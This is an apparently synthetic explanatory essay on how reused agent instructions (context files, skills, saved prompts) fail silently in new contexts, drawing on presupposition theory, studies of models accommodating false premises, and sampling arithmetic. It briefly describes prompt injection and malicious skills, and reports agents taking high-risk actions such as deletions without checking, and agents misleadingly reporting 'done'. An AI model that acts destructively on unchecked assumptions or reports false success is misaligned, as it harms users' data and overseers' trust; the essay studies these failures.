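# Reusing one agent instruction in many contexts: hidden assumptions and silent failures

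## Reusable instructions and the contexts they run in

A reusable agent instruction is a text that directs an AI agent in more than one setting. A company might send the same paragraph to a coding agent in each of its repositories (a repository holds one software project's files and their history). A team might keep a file of rules that its tools load at the start of every session. Strangers might download a packaged procedure from a public site. Usually the writer had one setting in mind and tested the text only there, if at all. When another setting differs in a way that matters, the agent may stop with an error, or it may finish and report success even though the result is wrong.

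### Agents, harnesses and the texts that direct them

A language model takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It receives a task, works out a next step, calls a tool (to read a file, say, or run a command), takes in the result and repeats this until it has finished. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer between the model and the machine. The harness holds the connection to the model, registers the tools the model can call, runs those calls and controls how much of the conversation so far still fits into the model's input. Examples include OpenCode, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some harnesses offer web search and can start several sub-agents at once, while others offer little beyond reading files, writing files and running commands, so the choice of harness can determine whether an agent can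 carry out an instruction at all.

One form of instruction is the prompt, the request that a person types or a script sends for a particular run. A saved prompt that a script sends to five hundred repositories is a reusable instruction, even if its author thought of it as a one-off.

A context file holds standing instructions for one repository and has a name the harness looks for, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much these files differ by comparing a web framework's 20-line file with another project's file of 329 lines in 74 sections. In the paper's classification of contents, 62.3% of files included build and run commands and 67.7% described the architecture, but only 14.5% covered security. Most of this content is fact about one project at one time, such as which command builds it and where the tests are.

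A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the harness loads only each installed skill's name and description at startup, which takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The agent reads the full instructions once it judges that the task calls for them, and opens the extra files only as needed. So the agent decides whether to use a skill based on a description of at most 1,024 characters. In practice, the folder often contains only SKILL.md. In *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) report that 514 of the 601 skills they found in open-source repositories had no scripts, references or other resources.

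From here on, "context" means everything around the instruction in one run: the model, the harness, the environment (the machine, its installed software, the repository), the data, the user and the permissions. This is wider than the sense used by Galster and colleagues, for whom context is the complete input to a single model call. The name "context file" also comes from that narrower sense.

### How one text comes to run in thousands of places

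A context file gets reused even if it never leaves its repository. Everyone who copies the repository gets the file too, and every new session loads it again, perhaps with a newer model and certainly with code that has changed since someone wrote the file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers do maintain these files, in short bursts, but they mostly add lines and seldom delete them. An instruction can therefore easily stay in the file months after it stops being true.

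Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains how an organisation can install one set of instructions on all its developers' machines. Claude Code then loads those instructions in every session and every repository, and individual developers cannot switch them off. Anthropic's sample text includes "Always run `make lint` before committing." That command, which conventionally checks code for style and simple errors, exists only in repositories where someone has defined it. Instructions can also spread by accident. Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md in the folders above the one where it starts, so in a large shared repository one team's rules can end up in another team's session.

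On the same page, Anthropic recommends concrete instructions ("Run `npm test` before committing") over vague ones ("Test your changes") because models follow them more reliably. That is good advice for a file that stays in one project. But if the file is reused elsewhere, each concrete command adds an assumption that must hold there, while the vague version would still apply.

Common formats have made instructions even easier to move between tools. OpenAI (2025) handed AGENTS.md to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, as an open format that any coding tool can adopt, and CDO Magazine reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects and tools had adopted it. Galster and colleagues counted 301 cases in which a CLAUDE.md file did little more than point to an AGENTS.md, so the same text was serving at least two harnesses. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world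 with Agent Skills* (2025), the company also published its skills format as an open standard in December 2025 so that skills would work across platforms.

Counts of such texts vary by source. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for OpenAI's Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot. Galster and colleagues scanned a different sample of established projects in February 2026 and found 4,768 files in 2,586 repositories. Chen and colleagues counted more than 118,000 skills on two distribution platforms, with 28,990 on clawhub.ai and 89,280 on skills.sh. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) used a public dump of skills.sh alone that held 133,149 skills, and *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than a million from GitHub.

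These totals overstate how much reuse there is, since most skills have hardly any users. Chen and colleagues found that 89% of skills on skills.sh had fewer than 86 downloads, while a handful had between ten thousand and a million. Many public skills have defects even where they were meant to run, but if we set those aside, the few popular skills matter most, because a mistake about the reader's setup in one of them goes out with every download.

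### Home context, hidden assumptions and two ways to fail

An instruction's home context is the context in which its author wrote and tested it. A hidden assumption is a condition that the instruction needs in order to work but does not state. Chen and colleagues observe that skills carry hidden assumptions about the model, the harness and the user's environment. The skill format has an optional `compatibility` field where an author can declare some of these, with examples in the specification such as "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv". According to the specification, most skills do not need the field, which may be true for software requirements. But there is no field for conditions on the material the agent will work on, so these reach the agent only if the author includes them in the instructions.

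When a hidden assumption is false, the run can fail loudly or silently. A loud failure gives some sign of the problem, such as a command returning an error, a build breaking, or the agent stopping to ask a question. In a silent failure, the run ends with a wrong result and no error, question or warning.

A small example from Java programming shows both. The example is hypothetical, but the facts about Java are real.

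AutoValue is a Google library that generates "value classes", in which any two objects with equal field values count as interchangeable, such as two objects for the same date (Bourrillion and McManus, *AutoValue*). The programmer lists the fields, and AutoValue writes the repetitive code, including `equals`, which decides whether two objects count as the same, and `hashCode`, which computes a number from the fields so that collections can find an object quickly. Java later added records, a built-in feature for much the same purpose. A complete record can be as short as `record Point(int x, int y) { }`. Records appeared as a preview in Java 14 and 15 and became permanent in Java 16 (Bierman 2020, *JEP 395*).

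Suppose a developer writes the instruction "replace AutoValue classes with Java records" and tries it in a Java 21 repository whose value classes hold strings, integers and immutable lists. The agent rewrites the classes and updates the code that uses them. The build succeeds, the tests pass, and the result is correct. The developer then saves the instruction and sets it to run in every repository.

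One of the other repositories is still on Java 11, which is unsurprising because AutoValue works from Java 8 onwards. The Java 11 compiler doesn't support records, so it rejects the new code and the build breaks. The failure is easy to notice, and someone loses a few minutes to it.

Another repository is on Java 21, like the first, but one of its value classes describes a file by a name and a fingerprint, and stores the fingerprint as an array of bytes (`byte[]`). With AutoValue, according to the user guide as Debian distributes it, the generated code compares the values stored in such an array. Two objects built from the same name and the same bytes are equal. A record behaves differently. The Java documentation's *Class Record* page specifies that a record compares each component that is an object by calling that object's own `equals`, and an array in Java counts as an object whose `equals`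 checks only whether the two arrays are one and the same array in memory. Error Prone's *Record components should not be arrays* spells out the consequence: two distinct arrays are never equal in a record, even if their contents match. (The example needs an array of bytes or numbers. AutoValue does not allow arrays of objects, such as `String[]`, in the first place.)

The migrated code compiles, because a record can have an array as a component, but it now behaves differently. If the program reads the same file twice, it treats the two descriptions as different files. A set that should contain each file once keeps both descriptions. A cache that looks up earlier results by description finds nothing, so the program repeats the work. The only sign may be a log line with something like `[B@723279cf` where the bytes used to appear.

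Whether the tests catch this is partly luck. A test that builds two descriptions from separate arrays and expects them to be equal will fail, but one that copies a record by passing its components to the constructor will pass. The Java documentation guarantees that such a copy equals the original, which holds here because both contain the same array. Automatic code checkers can also catch the mistake. Error Prone, which inspects Java code during compilation, has a rule against array components in records, and SonarSource publishes a similar one for records that keep the default `equals`. The agent's change would produce a warning in a repository that runs either rule, but the same mistake can go unnoticed in one that runs neither.

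Large companies, including Spotify, use agents to run migrations like this across many repositories. *AutoValue to Records migration prompt* (mbruggmann, 2025) is a published example, and it is far more careful than a single-sentence instruction. It includes an instruction to leave AutoValue in place if the build uses a Java version without records, so the Java 11 problem becomes a stated precondition instead of a hidden assumption. It does not cover array fields, and none of its worked examples has one. The agent must also modify the surrounding code "until the tests pass", but the tests in the file-fingerprint repository could pass with equality broken. Parts of the prompt still depend on its original context. For example, the agent must register a plugin in a build macro called `service_java`, which not every Java project has.

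One prompt is weak evidence, and its author may never have had an array field to migrate, in which case the omission did no harm. Still, the pattern is what one would expect. The first time the instruction runs on an old repository, the author learns about the Java version from a compiler error and adds a line. The array fields cause no error, so nobody is alerted to the omission.

### Wrong goals and hostile text

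Goal misgeneralization, a better-known problem in AI safety, resembles the failure of a reused instruction because in both, a change of setting exposes a difference that the original setting concealed. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in all its training situations, then competently pursues the wrong goal when the two differ. For example, an agent trained on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level might learn to run right, and run straight past a coin that is somewhere else. The fault is in the trained model, and rewriting a sentence in the prompt may not remove it. In the Java example, the model may have no wrong goal. The problem is a mismatch between the instruction and the repository, which one more sentence about array fields could fix.

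In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the agent obeys them as though they came from its user. A malicious skill can do similar damage, so Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest before use, with particular attention to code dependencies and connections to outside networks. These precautions would not have helped here. The developer who wrote "replace AutoValue classes with Java records" is a trusted colleague, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the instruction, which the agent follows.

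## What an instruction takes for granted

For more than a century, philosophers and linguists have studied presupposition, which is how a sentence can depend on something it does not say. Simons (2010), in *Presupposing*, points out that the technical idea is close to the everyday one of assuming something or taking it for granted. The theory developed around statements, but much of it also applies to commands. It accounts for some of the hidden assumptions in a reused instruction and helps explain why an agent can accept them without comment.

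### From the king of France to the staging branch

The classic example is "The king of France is wise", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell counted the sentence as false. Peter Strawson argued in *On Referring* (1950) that the speaker says nothing true or false, because "the king of France" refers to nobody. Strawson also distinguished a sentence from its uses. People who said these words under Louis XIV and under Louis XV were talking about different men, so only a particular use of the sentence can be true or false.

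A saved instruction works the same way. "Delete the staging branch" has no fixed target until somebody runs it in a particular repository. A branch is a parallel line of work in a repository, and a staging branch usually holds code awaiting release. An agent can obey or disobey a command, but the command itself is not true or false. If the repository has no staging branch, an agent that deletes nothing has neither obeyed nor disobeyed, and reporting "done" would be misleading.

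Robert Stalnaker moved the focus from sentences to speakers. In *Assertion* (1978) and related papers, speakers presuppose whatever they treat as common ground, roughly the information that everyone in the conversation accepts and expects the others to accept. Two engineers on one project can say "the staging branch" because both know which branch that is. An agent given the same words in another repository lacks that shared knowledge and has only the text, whatever the harness loads, and what it can find by looking.

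In *Presupposition and Linguistic Context* (1974), Lauri Karttunen asked which contexts satisfy a sentence's presuppositions, and analyzed long sentences clause by clause. In "France has a king, and the king of France is bald", the first clause states what the second presupposes. An "if" clause can do the same. "Delete the staging branch" presupposes that the repository has a staging branch. "If there is a staging branch, delete it" makes that presupposition a stated precondition, so the instruction also works in a repository without one.

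Irene Heim's *On the Projection Problem for Presuppositions* (1983) stated this as a rule about the hearer's information. Let *c* be the set of situations the hearer cannot rule out, and *p* the set of situations in which the presupposition holds. The context admits the sentence only if every situation in *c* is also in *p* (*c* ⊆ *p*). An agent that has just opened an unfamiliar repository cannot rule out that it has no staging branch, or three, so the context does not yet admit the command. Listing the branches would show whether there is exactly one. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this test to agents' actions and derive from it a standard for when an agent should look something up or ask.

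### One command, word by word

A developer might save the instruction "delete the old staging branch again after the tests pass" as a clean-up step to run after each release. A common way to find a sentence's presuppositions is to negate it or turn it into a question and see what it still suggests. "Don't delete the old staging branch again" and "Did you delete the old staging branch again?" both still suggest that the branch exists and that somebody has deleted it before. The word that creates a presupposition is called its trigger.

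| Trigger | What the command takes for granted | A repository where this is false |
|---|---|---|
| "the" (old staging branch) | One old staging branch exists, or one stands out | It has no staging branch, or three old ones |
| "again" | The branch was deleted or absent before, and has come back | The branch has been there from the start |
| "the" (tests) | There are tests, and it is clear which ones count | It has a two-minute suite and a separate overnight suite |
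| "after" | The tests will pass | One test has been failing for months |

"Old" also suggests that there is a newer staging branch, though less strongly, since a speaker might only be describing the branch.

The word "again" is the best clue to the context the instruction was written for. If the branch keeps coming back, a release script probably recreates it each time, and deleting it does no harm. In a repository where people created the branch by hand and still work on it, deleting it could destroy work they need.

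"After" causes a different problem, because the command doesn't cover what to do if the tests fail. One agent might stop. Another might edit the code until the tests pass. A third might take "after" to mean only the order of the steps and delete the branch whatever the result.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) objected to the idea that "the" requires exactly one candidate. If a dog gets into a fight with another dog, we can still call the first one "the dog". Lewis concluded that "the F" means the most salient F, the one that stands out at that point in the conversation. For an agent, what stands out may depend on what it read last. If an instruction refers to "the old staging branch" and a search returns three, the agent may settle on the top result and carry on, even though the author would have meant a different one.

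### Conditions that no word marks

The table leaves out most of what could go wrong. There are also conditions that no word in the command indicates. The agent needs permission to delete branches on the shared server, nobody should have unfinished work on the branch, and ideally the deletion should be reversible.

Many ordinary instructions have the same gap. In "save the report in the output folder", the word "the" suggests that the folder exists, but nothing suggests that the agent can write to it. "Add up last month's invoices" requires the amounts to be in one currency and a time zone to decide which invoices fall in last month. The earlier instruction to replace AutoValue classes with Java records went wrong on array fields, and nothing in the instruction gave a reason to consider them.

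One response is to apply the theory more broadly. The MIT lecture notes *Philosophy of Language* distinguish a semantic approach, on which presuppositions belong primarily to sentences, from a pragmatic one, on which they belong to people or their attitudes. On the pragmatic approach, a developer who takes a writable folder for granted presupposes it, even if the instruction contains no trigger. That seems a fair use of the word, but it makes presuppositions harder to find, because a reviewer can search a text for triggers but not for its author's attitudes.

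J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts helps identify some of the remaining assumptions. Austin called the circumstances a speech act needs to succeed its felicity conditions. For example, a person who names a ship must be entitled to name it. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to classify instructions whose background assumptions are false or whose preconditions cannot be met. A reviewer can check an instruction for these problems too, but still has no complete list of what to check.

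John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that such a list was impossible to complete in practice. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars), which must be unbroken and fit each other. However many requirements we add, someone can think of another. The impossibility of listing every condition for an action to succeed is called the qualification problem.

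McCarthy proposed solving this with a rule of default reasoning. Roughly, we assume that the only obstacles are the ones that follow from what we know, so the boat will work unless we have reason to think it won't. An agent needs a default like this to get anything done, but the assumption is wrong when there is an obstacle that the agent has read nothing about.

The problem limits every remedy for hidden assumptions. Adding a precondition after each failure makes the instruction safer, but the list is never complete. Automatic checks cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and so do software contracts, which state what must hold before a piece of code runs. Asking the user helps only with doubts the agent already has.

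I would be wrong to conclude from this that listing conditions is pointless.

Some conditions fail far more often than others, and some failures are far more serious, so a short list of the likely and serious ones can still prevent a lot of damage. A language model also doesn't depend entirely on the author's list. Its training data probably covered arrays in Java records, so it could supply the missing condition itself. Whether models do this in practice needs to be tested.

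### How a cooperative reader fills the gap

Suppose a new employee hears that the printer on the second floor has jammed again. The employee learns that the floor has a printer and that it has jammed before, and will probably not ask about either. Karttunen had already observed that ordinary talk is full of such leaps. The listener's adjustment is usually called accommodation, a name that Abbott (2006), in *Unaccommodating presuppositions*, traces to Lewis's paper.

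Lewis's rule is roughly that if someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and "provided that nobody objects". In Heim's terms, the hearer keeps only the part of *c* that lies inside *p*. The agent in the unfamiliar repository stops considering that there might be no staging branch, or three, without having looked at any branches.

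Lewis contrasted conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the strike zone that the batter lets go by). A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and the count is still three. Conversation is more forgiving because much of its "score" depends on what the participants accept. Lewis imagined two people planning a theft, one of whom says "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." If the other person accepts this, the plan now includes a getaway car even if it didn't before, but the remark can't add a side gate to a building that lacks one.

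Agents run into both cases. A missing output folder is like the car, since the agent can create one, although nobody may think to look there for the report. The number of staging branches is like the gate. Permission is harder to classify. In another of Lewis's examples, a person in charge makes an action permissible just by saying that it is. An agent might treat "delete" in a saved instruction as this kind of permission, even though the instruction's author had authority over only one of the repositories where the agent now runs.

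Zhao and colleagues cite a later point of Stalnaker's, that a hearer cannot accommodate a missing presupposition when it is unclear which of several candidates the speaker means. The natural response is to ask. But in an unattended run the instruction's author is absent, and often the user is too. Only the agent can then object, so silence from the others does not count as agreement.

The agent's final report can also hide the gap. "Deleted the old staging branch" repeats the instruction's "the", so it reads the same whether the repository had one such branch or three.

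### Loaded questions put to language models

Most of the evidence on how language models handle false presuppositions comes from questions. In *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) attribute models' failures to challenge harmful beliefs to accommodation, the habit of going along with what a speaker takes for granted. Epistemic vigilance is the opposing habit of checking whether what others say is true. If they are right, a model might go along with a claim even when it can identify the claim as false.

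Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested something close to this. They asked three models about the published positions of four German parties on 38 political claims. Direct questions ("Is it true that the party favours this?") measured what a model knew. Loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that the party favoured something it opposed, measured whether the model would correct the user. Each model answered 882 loaded questions three times, and human annotators judged the answers.

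GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%, with the rest too vague to classify. Mistral-7B accepted it in 64.1%, and Llama-3-8B's answers were mostly vague. GPT-4o did better on claims it knew to be false, but even when it had answered all six direct questions about a claim correctly, it rejected the loaded version all three times in only 52.7% of cases. The MIT lecture notes discuss whether accommodation only fills gaps in what the hearer believes or can also override existing beliefs. For GPT-4o it sometimes did override them, at least in what the model wrote.

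Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate human face-saving, the habit of avoiding open contradiction. GPT-4o's direct answers fit this explanation, as they were right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. But a simple bias towards "yes" could also explain the gap. The evidence is also limited to three models from 2024.

A larger and more recent test is that of Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They gathered about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each one to the models in five forms. The mildest was a neutral question, such as whether the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile. The strongest was a demand for a report confirming that it is. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its labels matched those of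 human annotators closely (an F1 score of 0.93 on 397 responses). The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on were:

| Form of the request | Accuracy on false claims | Accuracy on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Mild presupposition | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Clear presupposition | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Request for an article | 70.3% | 88.9% |
| Demand for a report | 58.8% | 91.4% |

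The model's knowledge was the same in every row, but it agreed more as the wording became more insistent, which raised its score when the claim was true and lowered it when the claim was false. Reasoning made some difference, since without it the same model scored only 45.3% on false claims in the last row. With medium reasoning, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B fell from 78.8% to 29.6%.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim.

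Newer models vary a lot by vendor. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every vendor's models accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to push back against more than 70% of them. The model-comparison site Arena found that OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 12% of nonsensical prompts and GPT-5.4 detected 48%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected 48% and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro only 37%. Arena also found that reasoning made detection worse in several model families, whereas Sathyanathan and colleagues measured modest gains from reasoning. Both findings may well be right, because the prompts differ and spotting nonsense is a different task from knowing where the Sphinx is.

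Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods which catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones, so having models check every presupposition has a drawback. In one of their tests, on questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. About 13% of the 100 real user questions they labelled contained a false presupposition.

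At these rates, if 100 questions each rested on one presupposition and 13 of these were false, the checker would flag about 12 of the 13, along with about 21 of the 87 true ones. Nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored highest. Accommodation is sensible for most questions, which is partly why it is hard to remove by training or prompting.

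The answer itself also gives little warning that a question rests on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from a Reddit forum, and found that models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the false-premise ones 0.84.

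### How far this carries over to commands

Triggers such as "the" and "again" work the same way in commands as in questions, so there is some reason to expect models to respond similarly to both. The strongest requests in the Sphinx test were commands, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was least accurate on them. But a model told to write a report confirming a claim might comply because it takes the task to be persuasive writing, so not all of the drop in accuracy can be counted as accommodation.

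Other evidence comes from agents that use tools. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, studied how users' mistaken assertions affect the tool calls a model makes. According to Zhao and colleagues, models often accepted these assertions. Zhao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sahoo (2026) on additive requests, which ask for one more of something and so presuppose an earlier one. Models made fewer unsupported tool calls when the user stated the assumption outright than when the request only presupposed it, but two of the three models also made fewer justified calls. This suggests that an assumption is easier to miss when it is only implied by a word like "too" or "another".

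Bao and colleagues planted faults in agents' instructions. They started with tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could solve, then altered the assumptions behind those tasks. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 91% to 58% on operating-system and database tasks, and from 72% to 37% on tasks that called outside services. The agents could not ask questions in this condition, so some of these failures may have been unavoidable.

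Even when they could ask, agents facing a false premise or a missing value took high-risk actions without asking first in about 70% of the operating-system and database cases. That figure probably overstates how often they acted recklessly, because the measure counts only asking or not acting as safe. An agent that checked the database, found the problem and then acted correctly would count as unsafe.

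Questions are also an imperfect guide to instructions. A model can often judge the premise of a general-knowledge question from memory, but it can't learn from training how many staging branches a private repository has. An agent can usually find out by listing the branches, which a chatbot without tools can't do. A chatbot can correct a false premise in the same reply that answers the question, but an agent that mentions its doubt after deleting the branch may be too late.

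The 13% rate may not transfer either. People asking questions usually have their own situation in mind, whereas a reused instruction describes somebody else's. False presuppositions might therefore be more common in reused instructions, but none of these studies measured this.

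## Why success in one context says little about the others

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when a system's test cases differ from the cases people use it on. Most of their work concerns a fixed trained model and changing data. When a developer reuses a saved instruction elsewhere, the text stays the same but the context changes, sometimes including the model.

### What a test at home measures

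Let *s*(*I*, *c*) be the probability that instruction *I* gives a correct result in context *c*. It is a probability because an agent may act differently on two runs from the same starting point. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of all runs that take place in context *c*. The average success over the whole fleet of contexts is then

*S*(*I*) = Σ *p*(*c*) × *s*(*I*, *c*)

A test in the home context estimates one *s*(*I*, *c*) in this sum. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 repositories with one run in each, and the instruction always works at home. The home repository contributes 0.001 to the average, so the average could still be anything from 0.001 to 1. A hundred more test runs at home would estimate the home value more precisely but would not narrow that range.

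The worst case is the lowest *s*(*I*, *c*) in the fleet. It can't be higher than the home score, so an instruction that fails at home also fails in the worst case. But even with a perfect home score, the worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The home score is also likely to overstate how well the instruction works elsewhere, because the developer probably kept editing the text until it worked at home.

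An average of 0.001 is implausible. If all the repositories come from one company template, a developer has good reason to expect the result from the home repository to carry over to the others. But that reason comes from what the developer knew about the repositories before running the test.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how much damage a failure does. If an instruction to tidy up comments fails in 5% of repositories, someone can fix those later. But when an instruction deletes customer records, a failure in one context may outweigh success in 999 others.

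### Different inputs, or a different right answer

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the usual definitions of covariate shift and concept shift. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the correct response, and *A* and *B* two settings. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct response to each input does not: P<sub>A</sub>(*X*) ≠ P<sub>B</sub>(*X*), while P<sub>A</sub>(*Y*|*X*) = P<sub>B</sub>(*Y*|*X*). In concept shift, the relationship between input and correct response changes.

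Suppose the instruction "rewrite the dates in this file as year-month-day" was tested on files from a British office. Another British office sometimes types "mid-March" instead of a date. This is a change in the mix of inputs, and testing more files from the first office might have turned up a few such entries. An American office's file contains 03/04/2026, which means 4 March in America and 3 April in Britain. Here the same input has a different correct output, so no number of British files would reveal the problem, and the agent's output is a valid date under either reading.

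*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes of this second kind are common in tabular data because of missing variables, and data from the original setting may offer little insight into the new one. Here the missing variable is the country. Once the agent knows it, the American file is another input with its own correct response. In the AutoValue example, the missing variable was the Java version, since the text of a class doesn't show whether the repository's compiler supports records. For this kind of shift, naming the missing variable helps an author more than testing more files from the original setting.

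### Readings that agree at home

An instruction can also have several readings that give the same result in the context it was written for but different results in others. This is an example of underspecification, a problem already studied in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied the term to a training process that can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training setting. They retrained systems for images, medical scans, language and patient records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a model's random starting values. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. An ordinary test score supports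 a prediction about average performance on more data of the same kind, but the developers could not use it to identify which models would work well in other settings.

An agent told to "remove duplicate customers from the list" might match entries by email address, or by name and postal address. Both methods remove the same twelve rows from the author's list, so the author can't tell from that result which one the agent used. On another list, where some married couples share an email address, matching by email deletes one spouse from each of those couples.

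*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. The same words can therefore be clear in one context and unclear in another.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess what a prompt leaves out. The study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the requirements for its task. Automatic checks, which agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time, measured how often the output met each requirement. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now old.

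Leaving out a requirement lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on formatting requirements (70.7%) and much worse on conditional ones (22.9%), such as giving a weather warning where one is needed. This is a problem for reuse because a conditional requirement might never apply in the instruction's original context. o3-mini guessed unstated requirements somewhat better than Llama, and current models may well do better still, but a guess based on what people usually want will still be wrong in an unusual context.

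Running the instruction several times and comparing the results often fails to reveal such gaps, as Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Even ten matching results are weak evidence that an instruction is clear. One of their examples asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis took ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong on at least 10% of tasks as originally worded. With ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory wording, this rose to between 23% and 55%. The top of that range is a slightly unfair measure of the models, since a contradictory description may make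 the intended answer impossible to work out.

Accurate citations don't show that a report answers the question the user meant to ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They found that researchers' first questions often lacked the scope (such as a period or place), precise terms or preferences about the answer that appeared in later versions. When they removed such details from questions in three benchmarks, reports from GPT-5.4 and two open research agents met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. A saved request for "recent rules on home delivery of medicines" could therefore produce a well-sourced report about the wrong country, because the request doesn't name one.

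Stating every requirement can also make a prompt less effective. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was stated alone, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when a prompt stated nineteen together. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 47 programming problems where making the wording vaguer or removing details improved at least two models' results and worsened none. An author therefore has to choose which conditions to state, and needs some idea of which ones won't hold in other contexts.

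### How many repositories to check

The obvious way to check whether an instruction works across repositories is to try it on a sample. If 5% of 1,000 repositories violate one of its assumptions, the probability that a random sample of 30 includes none of them is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%.

If the violation rate is *q*, the chance of at least one violation in *n* random picks is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Finding at least one violation with confidence level *C* therefore takes *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *q*) picks, rounded up.

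| Repositories that violate the assumption | Chance that 30 picks include one | Picks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

These formulas treat the picks as independent, so they slightly overstate how many repositories a reviewer must check in a fleet of fixed size. A reviewer who never picks the same repository twice needs to check 258 of the 1,000, rather than 299, to reach 95% confidence at the 1% rate.

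Even if all 30 results are correct, the violation rate could be almost 10%. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, when no harm is seen in *n* patients and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. The guide also covers how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, which matters just as much when testing instructions.

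Finding one fault can give false comfort too. Suppose an instruction has ten hidden assumptions, each false in a different 1% of the repositories. A review of thirty randomly chosen repositories has a 96% chance of exposing at least one of them, and the author will fix what it exposes and feel that the review worked. But each assumption had only a 26% chance of being exposed, so on average the review finds two or three and misses the rest.

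Veterinary scientists use the same arithmetic to judge whether cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions behind it that usually don't hold: the test is perfect, all animals are equally likely to be infected, and all are equally likely to be tested. All three assumptions cause problems for instructions too.

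A reviewer who misses some violations is an imperfect test. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, which deals with foot-and-mouth disease, corrects for imperfect tests by multiplying each sample's chance of detection by the test's sensitivity. If a reviewer recognises only half of the violations, the 5% rate becomes an effective 2.5%. Thirty reviews then have a 53% chance of catching at least one violation, and 95% confidence requires 119 reviews. A reviewer who doesn't know how Java records compare arrays will miss every fault caused by that behaviour, however many repositories the sample contains.

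Violations also tend to cluster. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that formulas assuming independence don't suit animals that live in herds. Repositories are similarly grouped by team, because one team often uses the same build files and conventions in all of its projects. If a reviewer picks six teams and checks five identically configured repositories from each, the 30 checks amount to six independent ones. At the 5% rate, the chance of finding a violation drops from 79% to about 26%.

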